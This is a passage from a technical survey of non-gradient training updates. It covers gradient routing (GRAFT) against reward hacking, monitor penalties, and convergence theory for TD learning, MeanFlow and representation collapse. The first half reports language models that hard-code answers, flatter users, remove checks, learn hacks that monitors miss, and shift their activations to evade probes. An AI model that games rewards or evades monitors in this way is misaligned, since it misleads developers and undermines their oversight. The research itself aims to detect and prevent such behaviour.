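What F had learned carried over to some other tasks. On a set of programming problems with similar instructions, the full model hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, a method that is impossible in the original task. Deleting F reduced this to 9.9%, close to the starting model's 11.5%. The model trained with a penalty hard-coded answers on 28.8% of these problems, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. But when the researchers changed the instructions more, F made little difference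 to hacking in four of five variants.

Other methods did better in a milder version of the environment, where only half of the prompts allowed hacks. GRAFT had no advantage there over inoculation prompting, which asks the model to cheat during training and removes the request afterwards. A penalty can also work well if the developer knows which answers are hacks. In *Countdown-Code*'s own experiments, penalties based on the true hacking status kept hacking below 20% and preserved task performance. A suitable reward therefore exists, but a developer with only the partial monitor cannot specify it.

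### Six small environments and a larger model

To see whether the result held in other settings, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller language model, in six artificial environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" It earns 1 for the right answer and an extra 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. In other environments, the model could earn extra reward by flattering the user or by copying a list it was supposed to sort.

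Penalties and dropping flagged samples each nearly eliminated the flagged hacks, but the models kept using unflagged hacks at high rates. GRAFT brought both kinds of hacks close to zero, and the models still improved at the intended tasks. These results are averages over three seeds.

This version of GRAFT also penalized flagged answers in one-fifth of its samples. These anchor samples came from the same environment and had F switched off. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in a third. The researchers also tried anchor data made up of prompts that did not allow hacks. GRAFT still avoided hacking, even with 16 routed samples for every anchor sample, but the anchor data may have produced much of the improvement on the intended tasks.

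In a further test, the monitor also missed some hacks at random, in addition to those in its blind spot. Across detection rates from 100% down to 10% of the hacks outside the blind spot, GRAFT always led to less hacking than a penalty did, but often to worse performance on the intended task.

The largest experiment used supervised learning instead of a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks at a computer terminal. Half of the records contained hacks, and one-fifth of those hacks had labels. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for ways to cheat.

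With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest records each hacked about 30% of the time, and GRAFT without routing hacked about 80% of the time. Without the prompt, most methods, including GRAFT without routing, hacked less than about 5% of the time, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training seed. Even setting aside variation between training runs, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Ward and colleagues also note that refusing to cheat when told to is not always desirable, because the model is then not following instructions.

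### How the forget adapter changes what the other one learns

Apart from anchor training, R learns only from unflagged answers. At any given parameter setting, its update is the same as if the developer had dropped the flagged answers. Dropping them did not prevent unflagged hacks in the small environments, so any benefit of routing must come through F, which affects how often the model samples unflagged hacks and how much R learns from each.

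Ward and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. The simplest is that flagged hacks crowd out unflagged ones, because a model that already earns a high reward from flagged hacks has little to gain from exploring others. This explanation fits the arithmetic task, where the other two hacks never became common during training. It cannot explain the 32B result, because supervised training uses a fixed set of examples. It also doesn't explain the small environments in which the full model used unflagged hacks throughout training.

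The paper describes crowding out as lowering the advantage of unflagged hacks, which is their reward relative to the baseline. But GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of its baseline, so frequent flagged hacks do not raise it, although they can still make unflagged hacks rarer among the samples.

The baseline matters more here than in ordinary training. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged when all samples are used, because ∇log π then averages to zero. Over unflagged samples alone, it averages to ∇U, so the baseline affects how strongly R's update pushes towards or away from flagged answers. With the usual GRPO baseline, high-scoring flagged hacks would raise the average reward and give unflagged answers negative weights overall. The researchers found that this made the model without F less stable. With their baseline, the weights of the unflagged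 answers sum to zero for each prompt.

F could also make R's updates smaller, which the paper calls inoculation. If learning flagged hacks also makes unflagged hacks likely, the model has less to learn when it samples an unflagged one. Suppose the model produces an unflagged hack with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(R+F))) and an honest answer with probability 1 − p. The derivative of the hack's log-probability with respect to R is then 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.05 when p is 95%.

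But a more likely hack also appears in more samples. If the hack's reward exceeds the honest answer's by a fixed amount, R's expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the hack. This is about 0.01 when p is 1%, 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.05 when p is 95%. Crowding out therefore protects R by keeping p low, while inoculation protects it by making p high. If F raised an unflagged hack only to moderate probability, R could learn it faster than before.

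The third possibility is absorption, an effect Cloud and colleagues proposed for unlabelled text. Here it would mean that unflagged hacks mostly strengthen features already in F.

Little evidence distinguishes inoculation from absorption. In the 32B experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that first trains F on labelled hacks, then freezes it while training R on the rest. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. But if absorption were strong, one might expect the sizes of the gradients to differ clearly between the two adapters, and in exploratory tests on the small environments they did not. The evidence that GRAFT works, which comes from comparisons with and without routing, is stronger than the evidence about why it works.

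### When a penalty works better

If the full model hacks on every prompt, it produces no honest answers for R to learn from. Ward and colleagues saw this in a version of the sorting task where the model could not easily distinguish the prompts that rewarded copying. It copied the list every time and never learned to sort. GRAFT could not correct this, because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty worked slightly better, because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

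GRAFT can also lose useful skills. Unflagged honest answers update both adapters, so F may learn part of the intended task, and deleting F then removes that part. In many of the experiments, GRAFT did worse on the intended task than a penalty.

GRAFT can also fail to remove hacks if learning the flagged ones does not make F a good place to learn the unflagged ones. In a small addition environment, the monitor originally caught most of the hacks the model made before training. When the researchers swapped which hacks were flagged, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

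Ward and colleagues advise developers to weigh the risk that a model learns undetected hacks against the better learning that a penalty may allow. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. With one monitor, the developer can vary the share of anchor samples with a penalty, as in the small environments. It remains unclear how often routing's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because the researchers deliberately chose environments where penalties fail. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were also simple rules, not language models.

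### Better penalties and other losses

Wong and colleagues tested penalties with more realistic monitors and ten seeds per setting. One monitor was a large language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. In the programming environment, models still learned to hack in most runs under a simple penalty from either monitor. Stronger penalties prevented more hacking, but some produced models that gave only incorrect answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code.

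They also tried dropping flagged samples, which they call screening. With a probe, this prevented the shifts in internal activations that probe penalties had caused, but models still learned hacks that the probe missed. With a judge, screening brought no benefit. In earlier runs with a monitor that caught every hack, the same researchers found that a penalty held hacking at about 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. This fits the calculation above, in which dropping a sample gives it a weight of zero but a penalty can make its weight negative.

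Better design made a large difference in a medical chat environment, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. When the researchers flagged more answers, used easier problems, and either switched to a stronger judge or dropped the samples that the probe flagged, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. In a third environment, where the model could earn reward by inventing biographical details, a better judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but a better probe reduced it by only 9.

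These results make it harder to conclude from GRAFT's comparisons that penalties generally fail. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a judge penalty also reduced the hacking rate, from 99.9% to 31.6% in one small model and from 78.9% to 23.6% in another. Neither work compares its penalties with routing, so they do not show whether penalties or routing would do better with the same improved monitor.

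An added loss is another option besides a reward and a mask. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a loss that keeps the model's predictions for the words of the prompt close to those of the original model, but doesn't limit its answers in this way. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. The added loss is a function of the parameters, but it isn't a reward for answers, because two models could give the same answers and still predict the prompt differently. Like the penalty on R in the R + F example, it changes the inside of a network through an ordinary loss.

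### Routing without labelled answers

A monitor may not exist for hacks that nobody has anticipated. A 2026 blog post explored whether a steering vector could replace one. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, here the average difference between the activations for cheating and honest solutions to the same problems. If an answer resembled the cheating examples, its gradient would be sent to the adapter that would later be deleted.

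In the first experiment, this removed hacking, but so did an unrelated direction based on vampires and werewolves. The hacks had come from a different model to save time, so almost any direction could separate them from the trained model's own answers. When all the answers came from the trained model, the vectors classified them poorly. None scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

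The post then used the vector only to initialise two adapters, without a mask. One started in the direction of cheating and the other in the opposite direction. The full model hacked 53% of the time, and deleting the first adapter reduced this to 19.5%. But in a control with the two directions reversed, deletion still left hacking at 22%, so the vector's sign mattered little for the hacking rate. The use of LoRA adapters may also have limited the separation, given what Ward and colleagues found.

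### Choosing which parts of a gradient to apply

Masks and routing control where a network stores what it learns. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, proposes also choosing what a model learns from each example. Training on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate teaches a model both arithmetic and pirate speech. The proposed method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's activations as combinations of many learned directions, to split the gradient from such a text into components with readable labels. The developer could then keep the arithmetic components and leave out the pirate speech components.

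Goodfire argues that editing the update would make better use of human feedback. A reward reduces a person's opinion to a single number, whereas an instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate" identifies which part of the update to change. A language model given written principles could decide what to change for every example. Developers would not have to anticipate every unwanted pattern in their data, because they could see what the model was about to learn from each example.

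By the essay's own account, simply projecting out the pirate directions fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Projection changes the update but not the loss function, so training keeps reducing the loss along the remaining directions. Gradient routing relies on this effect, but if the developer doesn't plan to delete anything, the unwanted behaviour stays in the model wherever training puts it.

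Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether the proposal was an instance of "the most forbidden technique", some safety researchers' term for training a model against a tool for inspecting its internals until the tool no longer detects the problem. One commenter suggested that choosing gradient components might be different, because it does not penalise the model for what a detector finds. Another replied that this would help only if developers could correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the selection pressure would move to the components they did not understand.

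Goodfire's answer is to design methods that do not "fight" gradient descent. Goodfire reports that some ways of modifying the gradient have held up in its experiments, but the essay's most detailed example is a reward. To reduce false statements, Goodfire trained a model with a reward from a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. This worked over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect false statements when applied to the trained model.

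Since the copy never changed, the probe's score depended only on the text, which makes it an ordinary reward on behaviour. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, its score also depends on the parameters. The policy gradient treats that score as a constant, so the update is a semi-gradient. Blocking the gradient in this way did not protect the probes in Wong and colleagues' experiments, because the models' internal activations still shifted in ways that evaded detection.

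Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on that work, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. An intervention must therefore be very robust if a model can do well only by getting around it, but if another good solution exists, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn.

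By this reasoning, the pirate example is a hard case, because a model must learn pirate speech to predict pirate text. Reward hacking may be an easier case, because an honest solution often earns the full reward too. But in the arithmetic task, the penalised model still removed the check in about a quarter of its answers, even though an honest solution was always available.

Commenters on Nanda's post also argued that developers should keep tools for inspecting a model's internals out of training, so that the tools could serve as an independent check. If a developer trains against the tools and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have become harder to inspect. One commenter expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to solve reward hacking, without first showing that their detectors still worked.

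Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, in which case a change that defeats one could defeat the others. Nanda replies that a change that defeats one kind of probe won't necessarily defeat every other method, and that researchers should test this by experiment. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

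## What happens to convergence guarantees

If the update rule changes, the theorems that guarantee convergence may no longer apply. Most of them assume that the update is the gradient of a fixed function. Some still hold if the updates decrease a function without following its gradient, and some non-gradient rules have their own convergence proofs.

### What a true gradient guarantees

Suppose that the gradient of a loss L changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. One step of gradient descent with step size η then satisfies

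L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)|∇L|².

If η is below 2/β, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. Training therefore can't cycle, because returning to earlier parameters would mean returning to a higher loss. If the loss also has a lower bound, its total decrease is finite, so the squared gradient norms have a finite sum and must tend to zero. With η = 1/β, that sum is at most 2β times the gap between the starting loss and the lower bound. For a gap of 10 and β = 1, at least one of the first 2,000 steps has a squared gradient norm of 0.01 or less.

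Real training uses noisy gradients. Nota and Thomas state the usual result that if the gradient estimates are unbiased, and the noise and step sizes meet standard conditions, the true gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

A descent function V gives a similar guarantee if the update u meets two further conditions. It must align closely enough with −∇V that −u·∇V ≥ c|∇V|², and it must be short enough that |u| ≤ C|∇V|. If β is now the bound on how fast ∇V changes, V falls at every step when the step size η is below 2c/(βC²).

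None of this guarantees a good result. Training may stop at a poor local minimum, or the parameters may never converge. On the loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), for example, the gradient tends to zero while θ grows without limit. In the worst-policy example, the update had an exact potential, but that potential was not the intended objective.

### Without a potential or a descent function

When an update rule has no exact potential, the number a program prints as its loss may not track progress. A descent function may still exist, but the developer may be unable to compute it.

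Without a descent function, training can circle or diverge. Training on the circling field (−b, a) diverges with finite steps because each step moves along a tangent to the circle, multiplying the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the parameters are about 145 times as far from the origin after 1,000 steps.

The eigenvalues of the derivative matrix distinguish this field from the inward spiral (−a − b, a − b), which the symmetry test cannot do. Near a stationary point, the real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which a small displacement grows (a negative real part means it shrinks), and the imaginary part is the rate at which it rotates. The eigenvalues are ±i for the circle and −1 ± i for the spiral.

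Rotation also lowers the largest step size at which updates converge. With eigenvalues −α ± iΩ, they converge only if the step size η is below 2α/(α² + Ω²). For α = 1, the limit is 2 without rotation (Ω = 0) and about 0.02 when Ω = 10.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, with its stop-gradient on the target, is the oldest well-studied case. Its expected update is generally not a gradient.

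Suppose an agent moves around a ring of three states and stores a separate value estimate for each: v₁, v₂ and v₃. The expected update changes v₁ in the direction r₁ + γv₂ − v₁, where r₁ is the reward and γ is the discount. The other two updates have the same form. The update to v₁ depends on v₂, with derivative γ, but the update to v₂ does not depend on v₁. The matrix of derivatives is therefore asymmetric, so the expected update is not the gradient of any function.

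Training still converges. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors in the three estimates, half the sum of their squares changes at the rate

γ(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁) − (e₁² + e₂² + e₃²).

Since e₁e₂ is at most ½(e₁² + e₂²), and likewise for the other products, this rate is at most −(1 − γ)(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²). The squared distance from the correct values is therefore a descent function. A developer can't plot it during training, because doing so requires knowing the correct values.

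The argument depends on how often training visits each state. In the ring, each state is the current state as often as it is the next one, so the squares balance. The same balance holds in the long run whenever the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the policy whose values the program is estimating.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that temporal-difference learning converges if the data is on-policy and the estimates are linear in the parameters. As Nota and Thomas summarise it, the result covers a finite set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, under standard conditions on the features and step sizes. The final error is at most the smallest error the features allow, multiplied by a factor that depends on the discount.

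With other data, training can diverge. Suppose state A leads to state B, B ends the episode, and there are no rewards. A single parameter θ gives the estimates θ for A and 2θ for B, so the correct value is θ = 0. Training on A changes θ at the rate 2γθ − θ, and training on B changes it at the rate −4θ. If both states appear equally often, the two rates add up to (2γ − 5)θ, and θ goes to zero. If training uses only A, θ moves away from zero whenever γ is above ½. With γ = 1, this is the earlier example of the semi-gradient of ½(θ − 2θ′)².

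Training can diverge even if it includes every state, when the proportions are wrong. In a counterexample Baird published in 1995, training visits all states equally often, and the parameters grow without limit even though they can represent the correct values. Even on-policy training can diverge if the estimates are nonlinear, as they are in a neural network.

### Restoring a loss

Baird's remedy, the residual-gradient method, differentiates the target as well as the prediction. This makes the update a true gradient of the squared error, but that error must then be the right one to minimize.

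Suppose a starting state leads to the left or right state with equal probability. The left state then gives a reward of 1 and the right state gives 0. Without discounting, the correct values are ½ for the start, 1 for the left and 0 for the right. Gradient descent on the average squared error over the sampled steps instead gives ½, ¾ and ¼. The squared difference between the starting estimate and the next one includes the random variation between left and right, and a full gradient reduces this variation by pulling the left and right estimates together.

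The developer can correct this by sampling two independent next states from each state, one for the error and one for its derivative. That usually requires a simulator, because an agent in the real world observes only one next state per step.

Later "gradient temporal-difference" methods don't need the second sample. They descend a different error, which measures only the part of the mismatch that the features can represent and is zero at the ordinary temporal-difference solution. These methods converge with linear estimates even on off-policy data, but they need a second set of parameters to estimate the expected error, and usually a second step size. They also often learn more slowly than ordinary temporal-difference learning when that method works.

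### The stopgrad regression principle

Shen and colleagues describe a general class of updates whose stationary points are easy to find without restoring a loss. The loss must have the form

½E|f(x) − stop(T[f, y](x))|²,

where f is the learned function, x is the input and y is a random label. The target T may use f in any way, including its derivatives, but f can appear only once outside the stop-gradient. For a fixed f, the target must also be a linear function of y plus a constant.

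The update at x is then proportional to T − f(x). Averaging over the labels replaces y in the target with its mean ȳ(x), because the target is linear in y. The expected update is zero exactly when

f(x) = T[f, ȳ](x),

so the stationary points are the fixed points of the target operator, the functions that T leaves unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the average target is continuous, that the data cover the whole input region, and that training can change f freely at every input.

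A step of size 1 replaces f with T[f]. The repeatedly retrained forecaster followed this iteration with T(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, which converges to its fixed point, 0.6. For the loss ½(θ − 2θ′)², the operator doubles θ, so the iteration moves away from its fixed point, 0, unless it starts there. The principle therefore identifies stationary points, of which there may be several or none, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches them.

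Shen and colleagues also split the loss into two parts: half the mean squared size of the expected update, which is zero exactly at stationary points, and half the variance of the target. If that variance does not depend on f, the developer can compare candidates by their losses, because the loss reaches its minimum only at a stationary point. In temporal-difference learning the variance does depend on f, as the left and right states show, so a lower loss may mean only that the targets vary less.

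### MeanFlow and its missing solution

The same variance explains why MeanFlow, the image generation method described earlier, needs its stop-gradient. MeanFlow trains a function f to give the average velocity between times t and u, so a jump from x lands at F(t, u, x) = x + (u − t)f(t, u, x). The correct f satisfies

f = v + (u − t)(∂ₜf + (∂ₓf)v),

where v is the average velocity of all paths through x at time t. In training, the velocity of one sampled path replaces v. With a stop-gradient on the derivatives of f, the loss fits the principle, and Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is its only stationary point.

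Without the stop-gradient, training can also lower the loss by changing ∂ₓf, which multiplies the random part of the sampled velocity. In the earlier example with Gaussian data, this gives the loss a nonzero slope at the true map, so gradient descent moves away from it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the simplified loss, not to full gradients in general. The full gradient would be sound if the loss used the true average velocity, but that velocity is unknown during training.

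They also show that training with the stop-gradient converges, even though the update is not a gradient. In their idealised setting, the map after training time τ is

F_τ(t, u, x) = F₀(s, u, F*(t, s, x)),  s = u − e^(−τ)(u − t),

where F₀ is the initial map and F* is the true one. The trained map follows the true map from t to the hand-off time s, then the initial map from s to u. For a jump from time 0 to time 1, s is 0.63 at τ = 1 and 0.95 at τ = 3. Under mild further conditions, the error shrinks exponentially.

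The proof assumes unlimited model capacity and continuous, noise-free training. For three related methods, including an improved version of MeanFlow, it also assumes that earlier training has made the velocity estimate perfect. Numerical simulations on grids matched the formula almost exactly, but they solved the same idealised equations and did not train a neural network.

Results with real networks were more mixed. Shen and colleagues moved the stop-gradients in two existing methods so that both fit the principle, which roughly halved peak memory compared with the versions without stop-gradients. On CIFAR-10 images with 100 sampling steps, one method's score improved from 5.8 to 2.8, where lower is better, and the other's stayed at 2.7. With a single step, the second method's score worsened from 25.3 to 47.6. The second method's original placement has no known guarantee about stationary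 points, so having the guarantee did not predict which version would work better.

### Representations that collapse

Some self-supervised methods train a network to predict its representation of one version of an image from its representation of another version. Giving every image the same representation reduces the error to zero but destroys all useful information. This outcome is called collapse, and full gradient descent can lead to it.

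A one-dimensional example uses numbers from a simulation by Ponce and colleagues. The encoder turns the two versions x and y into ax and ay, and the predictor multiplies ax by b. Let x² and y² average 3, let xy average 2, and add the penalty 0.05(a² + b²). The full gradient changes a at the rate

−a(3b² − 4b + 3.1).

The bracket is positive for every b, so a always shrinks to zero. With a stop-gradient on the target ay, the rates for a and b are

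−a(3b² − 2b + 0.1) and −a²(3b − 2) − 0.1b.

Both are zero at a = b = 0.61, where the representation hasn't collapsed. The eigenvalues there are about −0.20 and −1.02, so training returns to this point after a small disturbance.

The collapsed point (0, 0) is also stable under this rule, so whether training collapses depends on the starting point. Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 random trials with a two-dimensional representation. Training with a stop-gradient avoided collapse in 82.0% of them, and using a slowly updated copy of the encoder for the target avoided it in 92.8%. They also prove that with linear encoders and predictors, descending the original loss always leads to collapse.

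A stop-gradient doesn't prevent collapse by itself. In the example, if the predictor is fixed at b = 1, a still shrinks at the rate 1.1a. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports a similar result for SimSiam, a well-known method of this kind, whose training fails completely when it has neither a predictor nor a moving average.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, connect collapse to samples that a network cannot classify consistently. In their model, training matches the representation of each sample to a learned representation of its class. A fraction r of the samples match every class equally. At a stationary point, these samples sit at the average v̄ of the class representations, and each class representation vᵢ satisfies

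vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄.

This forces every vᵢ to equal v̄, so the classes become indistinguishable. When r is small, the model collapses at about r times the rate at which it fits the ordinary samples. With r = 5%, accuracy can therefore improve for a long time before it starts to fall.

Under the full gradient, adding a linear predictor W does not keep classes apart. That would require a certain matrix to have an eigenvalue of 1/(1 − r), which is above 1, but none of its eigenvalues can exceed 1. With a stop-gradient, classes can stay apart in directions where W² has the eigenvalue 1 − r, and W² can have that eigenvalue.

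Yao and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits for 200 epochs. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept falling. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high but the loss levelled off at a higher value. They report one run of each version and note that rare collapses could still occur in longer training.

### Flipping the sign of some updates

A more extreme change is to move some weights up the loss gradient. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies this as a model of the brain, where the same signals can strengthen some synapses and weaken others.

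Their smallest network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its target is multiplication by s. The loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)², so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = s is a solution. Flipping the sign of the update to w₂ gives

ẇ₁ = w₂(s − w₁w₂),  ẇ₂ = −w₁(s − w₁w₂),

where the dots mark rates of change. On the solution curve, the derivative matrix has rows (−w₂², −s) and (s, w₁²). Its eigenvalues are 0, for movement along the curve, and w₁² − w₂². Only the solutions where w₂ is larger than w₁ in size remain stable. For s = 1, the eigenvalue is −3.75 at (½, 2) and 3.75 at (2, ½), although both points have zero loss.

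The flipped rule also keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights move along a circle. For positive s, the circle meets the solution curve only if w₁² + w₂² is at least 2s. The paper puts this boundary at s, but its equations give 2s. With s = 1, weights that start at (½, ½) circle forever under the flipped rule, whereas gradient descent from the same point reaches (1, 1). The flipped rule as a whole has no descent function, so the theorem of Shoji and colleagues does not apply.

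But gradient descent does worse than the flipped rule when the weights start at (1.5, −1.5). It keeps w₁ equal to −w₂ and approaches the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. The flipped rule moves the weights along a circle to about (−0.48, −2.07), where the loss is zero.

In large linear networks with one hidden layer, stability depends on which layer has the flipped weights. Ninou and colleagues found that flipping weights into the hidden layer made the solutions unstable once there were more than about 0.3 inputs per hidden neuron, almost regardless of how many weights they flipped. They could flip at most half of the weights in the output layer before the solutions lost stability.

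Losing stability had different effects in the two layers. In simulations with 220 neurons, flips in the hidden layer led to chaotic training and large errors. With flips in the output layer, the loss could spike after a tiny disturbance, but training often reached another low-error solution. The researchers rescaled the weights to their original overall size after every epoch, which may have helped keep training under control.

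In nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, flipping one of the 1,010 weights made training faster on average, at least with 500 or more training examples. Flipping more output weights reduced the advantage, and it disappeared when the target function was very complex.

### Reciprocity in physical learning

In physical learning, a material or circuit adjusts itself using its own response to errors. *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning* (Niu, Bi and van Wyk, 2026) studies networks that distribute a fixed amount of flow among their outputs. Learning changes the output error e at the rate −Re, where R is a matrix. In the paper's basic model, R is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and learning is preconditioned gradient descent.

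Adding an antisymmetric part to R makes the error spiral inwards. With three outputs, the fixed total leaves two independent errors, which is enough for rotation. The eigenvalues become −α ± iΩ, and half the squared error still falls at the rate α|e|².

As with the spiral (−a − b, a − b), no smooth metric can turn this update into gradient descent near the stationary point, because its derivative matrix there has non-real eigenvalues. A gradient flow would have the derivative matrix −G⁻¹A at that point, where G is the metric and A is symmetric, and such a matrix has only real eigenvalues.

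Rotation could help or hurt a single finite step, depending on the curvature. Niu and colleagues compared the average of a clockwise and a counterclockwise step with an ordinary step. The rotated steps never gave a lower loss when flow was evenly distributed, but they gave a lower loss in 94.5% of cases when flow was most concentrated. But over full runs of 30 epochs, learners with rotation finished with a higher loss on average. Letting them take full-sized steps whenever they did not rotate reduced the mean gap from 0.0080 to 0.0050. Each rotation also changed where later steps began, which cancelled most of the benefit.

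### Checks that need no loss

A developer without a reliable loss can still check whether the expected update is close to zero by averaging over many examples. Averaging is necessary because individual noisy steps may never shrink if the step size is fixed. Checking the parameters as well as the outputs also helps, because in the drifting two-block example the output settled while the parameters kept moving.

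Ponce and colleagues trained video models for 300,000 steps. The loss reached its lowest value early, and the lengths of the parameter steps did not tend to zero. With a stop-gradient, accuracy at recognising actions rose at first but fell late in training, whereas it levelled off with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The learning rate was fixed, so noise could partly explain why the step lengths did not tend to zero.

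Near a stationary point, the eigenvalues of the derivative matrix show whether training will stay there. If all have negative real parts, training with small enough steps converges from any nearby starting point. If any has a positive real part, small disturbances grow. An eigenvalue of zero makes this test inconclusive, which is common when solutions form a curve or surface. A large network's derivative matrix is too big to write out, but automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector, which is enough to estimate some of its eigenvalues.

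Eigenvalues describe only the area around one point, and a stable point may be useless, like the collapsed encoder at (0, 0). Developers therefore also need to test the intended result directly, on data held out from training. For a network with routed gradients, that means testing the part that remains after deletion, the same part that anchor training improves. For self-supervised learning, accuracy on a separate task can reveal a collapse that the training loss does not show. Accuracy can peak and then fall, as it did in the video experiment, so developers need to repeat these tests throughout training and keep earlier versions of the model.
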